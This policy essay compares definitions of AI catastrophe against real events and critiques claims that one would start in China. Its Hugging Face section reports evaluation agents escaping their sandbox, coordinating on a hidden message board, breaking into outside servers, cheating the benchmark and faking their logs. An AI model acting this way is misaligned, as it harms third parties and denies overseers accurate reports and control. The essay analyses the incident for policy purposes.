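These are good reasons for some rules to require an event, but they don't show that gradual harm is less serious or that law cannot deal with it. Workers who fell ill decades after breathing asbestos have won compensation, and governments limit air pollution without identifying the day it became dangerous. Accepted catastrophes can also lack a clear date, cause or culprit. People still dispute how Covid-19 began, and nobody knows exactly when the first person caught it, but few would deny that the pandemic was a catastrophe.

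It therefore seems sensible to keep the requirement of a discrete event in the definition of catastrophe and to use other terms, such as accumulated harm or disempowerment, for harm that builds up without one. A government that did this would still need separate rules and a separate budget for those harms.

### Counting harm by year or by model

A legislature could also keep a numerical threshold but drop the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. For example, it could add up all the harm to which a model materially contributed in 12 months and compare the total with $1 billion. All three versions of the $2 billion fraud would then qualify. Insurers already do something similar when they cap a policy's annual payout as well as its payout per event.

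If losses were totaled by calendar year, a fraud that cost $600 million from October to December and another $600 million from January to March would not reach the threshold in either year. Counting losses over any 12-month period would solve this. A company could also avoid a per-model total by releasing a slightly different model every few months, so the total would have to include close successors, just as emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would cover them.

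A threshold based on total harm also makes widely used models more likely to exceed it. A model with 100 million users exceeds the threshold if it contributes to $1.2 billion of harm, or $12 per user. A model with 1 million users that contributes to $300 million of harm stays below it, even though its harm per user is $300, 25 times as high. A regulator would need to look at the rate of harm as well as the total.

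The greatest difficulty would be proving that the model substantially contributed to the harm. Investigators can spend months on one explosion, but not on each of 10,000 payments, let alone millions of bad loan decisions. They could examine a random sample and estimate how many of the losses the model had substantially contributed to. That estimate would be enough to require a company to report and fix a problem, but it would be a weaker basis for shutting a model down, particularly if much of the harm was a year old.

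For emergency powers, a better compromise is probably to count losses with a common cause as one event. This would cover the nine-month fraud but leave out unrelated complaints that involve the same model. Yearly totals could separately trigger reports and investigations, where a mistake does less harm.

Neither method would detect gradual disempowerment, because people who lose influence may have no injury or financial loss to add up. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to estimate how far disempowerment has gone. One possible indicator is labour's share of national output. A fall from 60 to 30 percent within ten years would give officials a warning even if total output was growing and nobody could name a victim. They would still have to find out why labour's share had fallen, and whether people had kept their influence in other ways, such as by owning stock in the companies that replaced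 them.

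## Real events measured against the definitions

Six events, from a stock market crash that lasted minutes to Covid-19, show how the definitions differ when applied to real losses. Only one of them, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, involved modern AI. For the other five, the first question is whether the event was large enough to qualify, and the second is what would change if a frontier model had caused it.

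### The thresholds on one scale

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| PCS catastrophe in the United States | Not counted | More than $25 million in insured damage |
| SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| "Bounded" loss of control (Stix and colleagues) | No number | About $1.4 billion |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
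| *Dimensional Characterization* | Several million dead | No number |
| Global catastrophe, upper figures (Bostrom and Cirkovic) | 10 million dead | $10 trillion |
| Global catastrophe, newer threshold | A tenth of humanity, about 820 million dead | No number |

The highest threshold for the number of people harmed is about 16 million times the lowest. The widest gap is between OpenAI's "thousands" and the millions of deaths in the global definitions. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, falls in this gap. It killed far more people than OpenAI's threshold requires, but Bostrom and Cirkovic leave open whether an event of that size is a global catastrophe.

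### Six events

On 6 May 2010 a large investor started a computer program to sell $4.1 billion of stock futures. American market regulators explained the crash that followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The program aimed to make up 9 percent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By common estimates, nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared. A five-second automatic pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and most shares were trading normally again by about 3 p.m. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

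NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and wiped computers around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. In Ukraine the attack hit banks, hospitals and almost every government agency at once, and a minister told the journalist Andy Greenberg that "the government was dead". Nobody has confirmed a death from the attack. Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in damage, including $870 million at the drug company Merck and about $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

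The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019, according to the accident investigators. In both crashes, flight-control software relied on one faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. A US House committee found that, after the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration calculated that 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet without a fix, but let the planes keep flying.

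On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, a firm that analyses cyber risk for insurers, put the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Most of this was lost business. The outage disrupted hospitals but caused no confirmed deaths.

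Stauffer and colleagues used a range of 6 to 20 million deaths for Covid-19. The World Health Organization estimates that there were 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. In January 2022, the International Monetary Fund projected that the pandemic would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024.

| Event | Beyond a state's capacity? | SB 53's size threshold? | OpenAI's "severe harm"? | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion? |
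|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | No, an automatic pause and the exchanges dealt with it | No, the law excludes lost equity value | No, most of the value came back | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Arguably in Ukraine, not elsewhere | Probably, if a tenth of the loss was property damage | No, about $10 billion | No |
| 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | No, though a regulator mismanaged the risk | Yes, each crash killed more than 50 | No, 346 deaths | No |
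| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No, companies repaired their own computers | Probably not, since little property was damaged | No, $5.4 billion for the companies counted | No |
| Covid-19 | Yes, in many countries | Yes | Yes | Yes by lost output, and by most estimates of deaths |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | No, two companies contained it | No injuries and limited losses | No | No |

None of the six events came close to killing a tenth of humanity. Even Covid-19 killed about 0.2 percent of the world's population, by the World Health Organization's figure.

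The flash crash is the clearest argument for leaving share prices out of a definition of catastrophe. If lost market value counted, the crash's losses would have been about a hundred times NotPetya's, even though factories and ports kept operating as before. The CrowdStrike outage is an argument against counting only property damage. It cost several times SB 53's monetary threshold, but most of the cost came from cancelled flights and idle staff. The working definition includes economic potential, so the outage would qualify as a catastrophe if "large" meant $1 billion.

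Merck's insurers refused to cover its losses from the NotPetya cyberattack because its policies excluded acts of war, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers in 2023. A definition of catastrophe that excluded hostile acts by states might leave out NotPetya, one of the most expensive cyberattacks on record.

### Deaths against dollars

The 737 MAX crashes pass SB 53's threshold because of the deaths, and NotPetya probably passes it because of the damage. The amount of damage implicitly equated with one victim varies widely between definitions:

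| Threshold | Calculation | Money per person |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 billion ÷ 50 | $20 million |
| OpenAI, at the lowest figures that fit its wording | $200 billion ÷ 2,000 | $100 million |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, upper figures | $10 trillion ÷ 10 million | $1 million |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, lower figures | $10 billion ÷ 10,000 | $1 million |

US agencies have an official number for comparison, the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the Department of Transportation's value for 2024. The Environmental Protection Agency has used $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars.

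SB 53's ratio is therefore not far above the official values, while OpenAI's is about seven times the Transportation figure and Bostrom and Cirkovic's is less than a tenth of it. Bostrom and Cirkovic were describing worldwide disasters, and average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level. If people's willingness to pay fell in proportion, the Transportation figure of $13.7 million would become a little over $2 million. The gap between the ratios therefore doesn't show that OpenAI values lives more highly than philosophers do.

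SB 53 sets separate thresholds for deaths and property damage, whereas a valuation would convert the deaths to dollars and add them to the damage. An incident that killed 49 people and destroyed $999 million of property would not qualify under SB 53, even though its total cost would be about $1.67 billion at $13.7 million per life. An incident that killed 51 people and damaged no property would qualify, at a cost of about $700 million.

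Injuries distort the ratio further. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, but the Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5 percent of a life. Fifty-one such injuries come to about $73 million. The legislature probably chose 50 people and $1 billion as two separate signs of a very bad event.

### If a frontier model had been the cause

Putting a frontier model in charge of the selling program in 2010 would change nothing, because the loss still would not count.

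Whether NotPetya would meet the definitions depends on who was directing the attack. If Russian officers had used a model to write the software, the FRONTIER Act would probably cover it as a cyber weapon, but SB 53 probably would not. If an AI agent had launched the attack by itself, both would apply.

The 737 MAX is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a frontier model had controlled the plane's tail and made the same error. The crashes would have killed 346 people, but an error is not murder or assault, so they would meet SB 53's definition only if the model had "evaded the control" of its user. Lawyers for the families could argue that it had, because the Indonesian captain corrected the software more than 20 times and it kept pushing the nose down. The developer could reply that the software was following its design and that the pilots could have cut its power with a switch. If the model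 had only written the faulty code, the families could not make even this argument.

A CrowdStrike update written by a model would fail to qualify for the same reason, and it might not have damaged enough property anyway. A pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 would qualify if a model had given expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the model had instead helped a vaccine laboratory that then had a leak, the pandemic probably would not qualify, even if it killed the same number of people.

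### The attack on Hugging Face

Frontier models did cause the sixth event. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to find a flaw in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, which were supposed to be cut off from the internet, attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

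The trouble began in training runs two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages, and agents came to use the store as a message board. On 26 May one of them reached the internet through the store. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who later dealt with the problem did not realise how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the store out of service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were back on the internet.

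Many of the agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Agents began looking for solutions on other companies' computers. One broke into an application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and found nothing helpful. On 10 July another agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed on the public internet. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one and collected passwords for other systems.

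Some agents questioned the attack in their written reasoning. One called it "arguably unauthorized" but then mentioned the goal of finding a solution. Another agent paused, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that reported on METR's investigation.

The attack was also useless. Most agents had already obtained the hidden answers by cheating. They had read that the published version of the test also checked whether an agent had found the answer in the intended way, and they kept going to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version did not include. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the victim's similar conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

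Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face.

The known harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and its software packages were clean. It rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI adds that its agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, but that the incident did not affect its own customer data or products.

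Neither company seems to have published a total cost. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. This was a demand, not a measured loss, and $100 million in damage would still be a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) puts OpenAI's costs in the millions but cautions that the company may only have moved computing power from its existing research budget.

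The attack was too small to meet California's definition, but it otherwise fits well. Frontier models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and got around their developer's controls. A weekend of linked break-ins could reasonably count as a single incident. On the scale that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control, the attack would be a Deviation, the mildest degree.

### Whether California should have received a report

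An incident can be reportable under SB 53 without being a catastrophe. But Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why it was arguable whether the attack had to be reported. The attack injured nobody, so it was reportable only if it met the law's conditions for a model that deceives its developer. Writing in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought a materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest condition to show, because an attack with "limited monetary harm and no physical injury" falls far short of mass casualties.

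The case for reporting became stronger at the end of August. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks a lot like deception. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Having said this, the company would find it difficult to deny that the incident revealed a greater catastrophic risk.

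Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and he is probably right. The losses were far below the bill's $500 million threshold for critical harm, but it also required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of such harm, including a model acting in ways no user had requested. The FRONTIER Act would also require a report if the attack counted as a loss of control, even if no one was injured.

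### How near a miss it was

One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Whether it was also a near miss depends on what else the agents could have done with their access.

In the NotPetya attack, hackers broke into a small Ukrainian company that sold accounting software and sent destructive code to its customers as an update. Many organisations download models and software from Hugging Face. If the agents had been able to plant destructive code there, and had done so, the losses could have spread in much the same way. The agents were looking for test answers and had no use for wrecked computers, but it is not very reassuring that the outcome depended partly on their goal.

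The attack also faced defences. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, and an attack on its public files might have set off other alarms. When its investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, safety filters unexpectedly blocked their requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead used an openly available model on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. In a larger attack, victims without such a model ready might have lost time.

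### Whether an AI catastrophe has already happened

As of early December 2026, no publicly known incident in which a frontier model was a material cause appears to have crossed SB 53's threshold. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed other cases in which their systems entered outside organisations' computers without permission, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. None seems to have injured anyone or cost anything close to $1 billion.

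Deaths linked to AI misuse exceed 50 if separate attacks are added together. The Czech news report *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz) says Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, with over 70 deaths. In one of them, a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, eight people died. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier but had not told the police. Because these were separate incidents, their deaths cannot be combined to meet the threshold. Using AI while planning an attack is also a much weaker link than a material contribution to the deaths.

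War is the strongest exception. Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) points to militaries' reliance on AI software for surveillance and targeting. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Israel had used an AI audio tool to help locate a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, before an air strike in Gaza on 31 October 2023. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties.

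That was a discrete event with more than twice as many deaths as SB 53 requires. The law still would not cover it, because a specialised audio tool is not a frontier model and a military strike isn't listed conduct unless it amounts to a listed crime. The working definition of an AI catastrophe has neither limit, so the answer there depends on whether 125 deaths is "large" and whether the tool contributed materially. Officers chose to bomb a crowded area, but they might not have known where to aim without the tool. Someone who accepts 50 deaths as the threshold and counts acts of war could reasonably argue that an AI catastrophe has already happened, though none has under OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths.

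There are no recorded catastrophes involving frontier models, but models trained with more than 10^26 operations have existed for only about two years. If catastrophes occurred at random at a constant rate of 1.5 a year, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in two years, so the record rules out only very high rates. The record also includes only incidents that companies have disclosed or reporters have found.

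## The argument that an AI catastrophe would most likely start in China

No frontier model is known to have caused a catastrophe, so predictions of where the first one will start have to rely on indirect evidence. The best-known prediction comes from Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, both then at CNAS, who wrote in the *Foreign Affairs* article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China". A year later, Drexel and Withers wrote in their CNAS report of the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating there.

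The argument has five premises and two conclusions:

1. Accidents with AI deserve as much attention as AI weapons.
2. The Chinese state rewards speed, because it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030 and believes it is behind.
3. The Chinese public is unusually optimistic about AI, so it puts little pressure on companies to be careful.
4. Chinese officials have mishandled past crises, partly because reporting bad news can end a career.
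5. Censorship hides accidents, so the public cannot demand that anyone learn from them.
6. AI accidents are therefore likelier in China than elsewhere.
7. They would also be worse there, because officials would conceal the early signs.

### Chernobyl and the danger of accidents

Drexel and Kelley open with the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War came from a flawed reactor design and a series of operator mistakes, not from the nuclear war that preoccupied the superpowers. The explosion released 400 times as much radiation as the Hiroshima bomb. Estimates of premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands, and an area twice the size of London is still largely abandoned.

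This is good evidence that people can worry about weapons and overlook accidents. Chernobyl also supports the point about secrecy. Soviet engineers had seen signs of the design flaw at other reactors, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

The AI examples are weaker. Drexel and Kelley cite the flash crash, NotPetya and the medicine-design system that researchers altered, but the last two began as deliberate acts. These cases show that software can quickly cause widespread harm, but they provide little evidence of how often AI accidents happen, in China or anywhere else.

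### Haste and optimism

Drexel and Kelley use the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise China within a few years, to show that haste is dangerous. About 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961. They also mention the one-child policy, a rocket that crashed into a Chinese town in 1996 during a rush into the satellite business, and crumbling buildings that China has financed abroad.

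The famine shows what can happen when a government sets impossible targets and local officials are afraid to report failure, but it isn't evidence that ambitious targets usually lead to disaster. China also built the world's largest high-speed rail network quickly, and Drexel and Kelley themselves say that rapid technological progress accompanied its rise from poverty. The one-child policy has little bearing on AI because it was neither an accident nor a technology project.

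They also argue that a challenger normally takes more risks than the leader in a technological race. This is plausible, but companies race each other too, and an American company that has fallen behind another has much the same reason to cut corners.

The opinion figures come from an Ipsos survey published in 2022. Nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Their favorable view of AI products doesn't establish whether Chinese engineers skip safety tests.

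Kelley concedes part of this in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. She says optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous, and that the real problem is the loose safety culture, reckless ambition and habit of hiding disasters that produce it. But if hidden disasters explain the optimism, the survey and the hidden disasters are not independent pieces of evidence.

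### The record of past crises

The Chinese government covered up the 2002 SARS outbreak for about four months, according to Drexel and Kelley. The virus spread to other countries, infecting more than 8,000 people worldwide and killing 774. The government may have learned from the outbreak, since it later spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another such cover-up.

**Covid-19.** Those systems did not work as intended. China did not acknowledge that people could infect one another until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in December 2019. By then seven million people had left Wuhan. Officials harassed and detained doctors and journalists, and misled the World Health Organization. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, which let laboratories abroad start work on vaccines, but the authorities closed their laboratory the next day.

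The early concealment probably led to many deaths, but a democracy might not have contained the virus either. Several democratic governments had weeks of warning and still lost control of it, and the United States recorded more than a million deaths. Drexel and Kelley also suggest that the virus "may well have been" the result of a Chinese high-tech accident. Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, an opinion piece from 2026, calls the theory of a laboratory leak "still-unproven". If the virus came from animals, Covid-19 is evidence about how China responds to a crisis but not about how often it has accidents.

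According to Drexel and Kelley, at least a million Chinese people caught HIV in the 1990s from selling blood or receiving transfusions, though official estimates are far lower. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years to protect their careers, and many were promoted even after the facts came out. Those promotions make this case the best evidence for the claim about incentives.

But Britain had a contaminated-blood scandal too. Its health service infected more than 30,000 patients with HIV or hepatitis C in the 1970s and 1980s, and about 3,000 have died. A public inquiry concluded in 2024 that doctors, civil servants and ministers had hidden the truth. Elections and a free press did bring an inquiry and compensation, but decades late.

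In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had secretly edited the genes of human embryos, which had become the world's first gene-edited babies. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV but probably failed, and he may have made them more vulnerable to other diseases. Drexel and Kelley say he expected praise in China and at first received it, and that the government turned against him only after an international outcry. The case shows that an ambitious scientist could evade oversight. However, the experiment was deliberate and affected very few people, more than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it within days, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. One scientist's conduct is also weak evidence of how laboratories across China behave.

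SARS, Covid-19 and the blood scandal all grew over weeks or years, so concealment gave the harm time to spread. Concealment would matter as much if an AI system helped to release a virus. But if an AI system emptied thousands of bank accounts in a night, hiding it for four months would not increase that night's losses, though it could stop other banks from fixing the same fault.

### Whether a censored country can learn

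Drexel and Kelley call the effect of censorship "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. Public anger over toxic toothpaste in 2007 and poisoned infant milk in 2008 led to promises of reform, but Drexel and Kelley think it had little effect on safety. They contrast this with Ohio, where legislators worked on new rules after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in February 2023.

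The most useful published challenge to this argument comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese technology. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, he says people expect accidents in China because it lacks the strong democratic institutions, free press and active civil society that experts associate with the safe use of dangerous technology, and because its technology may advance faster than its regulation. Yet Ding found that China had achieved a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. The US Federal Aviation Administration pointed to China as a model when it was helping India to improve its aviation safety.

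Ding's explanation bears directly on the premise about bad news. Chinese aviation workers were afraid to report mistakes because they might be punished. American regulators had solved that problem by protecting people who reported, while China increased the punishment for *not* reporting and got similarly rigorous reports. International industry associations also helped. One airline's crash damages the reputation of every airline, so the safer airlines have a reason to press the weaker ones to improve, and airlines share data privately.

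This is strong evidence that a censored country can run some dangerous technology safely. By official counts, deaths in Chinese coal mines also fell, from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to fewer than 250 in 2020. Drexel and Kelley warn that the government routinely falsifies death tolls, but false counts alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

It is harder to say whether China would do as well with AI. Airlines and reactor operators had decades of accidents to study, agreed measures of safety, and foreign colleagues to compare results with. AI companies have much less of this. Ding himself says that preventive work is difficult because nobody knows concretely what an AI accident would look like, and that nuclear operators formed their world association only after Chernobyl.

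Chinese readers can at least find out what Western researchers fear. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes how Chinese websites circulate essays on AI risk with the politics removed. A financial news provider published a nearly complete translation of an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities". Chinese readers can therefore learn that AI systems might escape control, but perhaps not that the government might make this more dangerous. Foreign essays also cannot replace reports of accidents at Chinese laboratories.

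In the 2023 interview, Kelley said that few people in China were speaking out about AI's dangers and that whistleblowers had essentially no protection. Drexel doubted that the Chinese writers on the subject had much influence. This part of the argument is now dated, since Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported a "significant shift" over two years in how China's AI community viewed and discussed safety. A report for the same think tank by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts set up as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Drexel's later report, CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), still calls China's "deficient safety culture" probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, despite the government's regulations.

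His colleague Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, goes further and calls China's system of AI rules "an instrument of political control". Chinese companies must register AI products offered to the public, pass a security assessment before release and make their systems "reflect socialist core values". Remler is right that much of this protects the party, but the rules also give the government a way to stop a dangerous model quickly, if it chooses to. It has a list of every public model and can order a company to withdraw one.

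### Possible, likelier, and harmful abroad

People often conflate three claims about an AI catastrophe in China: that it could happen, that it is more likely there than elsewhere, and that it would harm other countries.

An AI catastrophe could certainly start in China. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems, and in February 2026 one of them, Zhipu, released a model that scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. The objection that China is too far behind to have systems worth worrying about, which Drexel and Kelley mention, is much less convincing now than it was in 2023.

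Whether a catastrophe would harm other states depends on its form. If faulty software poisoned the water supply of one Chinese city, it might kill thousands of people there but nobody abroad. An engineered virus would probably spread across borders, as SARS and Covid-19 did, and so would malicious code, as NotPetya did.

The claim that a catastrophe is more likely in China requires a comparison with other countries, and the evidence for that comparison is the weakest in the argument. The claim also matters least to U.S. planning. If an accident in China is possible and could kill Americans, the U.S. government should prepare for it even if one in the United States is just as likely.

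Drexel and Withers's definition of catastrophe counts events that the state mismanages, so if two countries had identical accidents, the one whose government handled them worse would have more catastrophes. Evidence about how China manages crises is therefore relevant to their claim about likelihood, but it doesn't show that accidents are more frequent there.

It can even be unclear where a catastrophe starts. Drexel and Kelley point out that people can steal or copy an American model and remove its safety features. Remler points out that anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models. If a company in Brazil modified a Chinese model trained on the outputs of an American one, and the modified model caused a disaster in Brazil, all three countries would have contributed to it.

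### One Soviet reactor and the accidents of democracies

Drexel and Kelley write that "from Chernobyl to COVID", history shows that the most acute risks of catastrophe come from authoritarian states. One reactor accident and a handful of Chinese crises illustrate this claim but are too few to establish it, especially since Drexel and Kelley chose cases that had gone badly in authoritarian states. They mention car crashes, scams and other small AI incidents around the world, but their main example of an industrial accident in a democracy is the Ohio derailment, which they use to show how democracies learn.

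Other cases fit less well:

- A gas leak at an American-controlled pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. India was a democracy. Ding mentions Bhopal as a reason to worry about *developing* countries, where technology may outpace regulation. China was much poorer at the time of the blood scandal than it is today, so some of its record may reflect poverty as well as dictatorship.
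- The 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear power station forced about 150,000 people from their homes. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called it man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner.
- In the autumn of 1957 the Soviet Union and Britain both had serious accidents at military nuclear sites. Soviet officials emptied villages without explanation and admitted nothing for three decades. The British prime minister suppressed the full report on the fire at Windscale, but the public knew about the fire, and the authorities banned milk from nearby farms within days.
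- After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, China's regulator grounded the plane the next day. The American regulator took two days longer.

These cases suggest that secrecy, weak regulators and commercial pressure are dangerous under any government, and that dictatorships are probably worse at warning people after something goes wrong. Famines are better evidence for the second point than Chernobyl is. Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever suffered a major famine, because journalists report hunger early and governments fear losing elections. His claim covers many countries and decades, and the famine during the Great Leap Forward fits it.

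A proper test for industrial accidents would count all the large ones in each country, divide by the amount of dangerous activity there, and adjust for wealth and for accidents that censors have hidden. Drexel and Kelley did not attempt this, and it would be a lot to ask of a magazine article. Without such a test, the evidence better supports the claim that accidents are worse in China than the claim that they are more likely there.

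### The country with the most capable systems

The amount of dangerous activity also matters for AI. Suppose American organisations use highly capable AI in 300 dangerous settings, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, while Chinese organisations use it in 100 such settings, each with a 2-in-100,000 chance.

| | Dangerous settings | Chance per setting | Total chance in a year |
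|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 300 | 0.001 percent | About 0.3 percent |
| China | 100 | 0.002 percent | About 0.2 percent |

In a hypothetical case, Chinese organisations could be twice as careless as American ones, and the first catastrophe could still be more likely to start in the United States. If bad crisis management then doubled the number of deaths in China, China could have the higher expected death toll. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the country with the more reckless organisations isn't necessarily the one where a catastrophe is most likely to start, or the one where it would be worst.

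Drexel and Kelley accept part of this, writing that the United States faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in developing new capabilities. But they reply that users can bring out dangerous abilities by tinkering with other people's systems, and that Chinese companies are good at adapting foreign inventions. This explains why a country slightly behind the leader can be dangerous, but not why it should be more dangerous than the leader.

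Known incidents don't settle the question either. The most serious warning so far came in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked Hugging Face. But Americans disclose more, and if Drexel and Kelley are right about censorship, a similar incident in a Chinese laboratory might never have become public.

### Chinese replies

Chinese writers also use Chernobyl as a warning, but they draw a different lesson from it. In Global Times (2026), a researcher at a state think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, writes that avoiding a "Chernobyl moment" in AI is an urgent test for the whole world. The proposals, which would be familiar in Washington, are standard safety reports, outside evaluators, official spot checks and stricter limits on models that could help with biological weapons. But the researcher insists that safety cannot depend on an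 "American plan" alone, and warns that if other countries have no part in making the rules, safety policy will become a technical barrier and a new way to distribute power.

An essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests that warnings about AI fail to bring countries together because they now compete over how to define the risk. The dispute over Drexel and Kelley's article fits this description fairly well. An American can use the claim that a Chinese accident is the greatest danger to argue for restricting China, while a Chinese writer can argue against the restrictions by calling exclusion the greatest danger. Neither claim is false just because it is politically useful, and the Chinese replies do not explain away SARS or the blood scandal.

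The distrust began before ChatGPT's release. According to CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), retired Chinese military leaders saw the Pentagon's principles for "responsible AI" as a bad-faith way to avoid negotiations on autonomous weapons. American observers, in turn, doubted China's sincerity because it wanted to ban only weapons that both killed indiscriminately and could not be recalled after launch.

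### Recommendations, and the risk of speeding up the race

In their article, Drexel and Kelley recommend that the United States limit the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, promote global safety standards, monitor advanced AI laboratories around the world and plan for accidents that cross borders. They note that the United States already watches for dangerous activity at Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space facilities. In the interview, Drexel also recommends limits on advanced chips. He thinks shared norms are worth having but does not expect China to follow them without solid verification. The 2024 CNAS report also recommends building resilience at home.

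Resilience is the easiest of these to defend, because stocks of medicine and backup payment systems help wherever a catastrophe starts. Monitoring is useful if it gives early warning, but a laboratory is harder to assess from outside than a reactor because dangerous software doesn't emit detectable radiation. Chip controls could reduce the number of dangerous systems in China, but they are justified only if the danger there is great enough to outweigh their drawbacks, or if there are other reasons for them, such as military ones.

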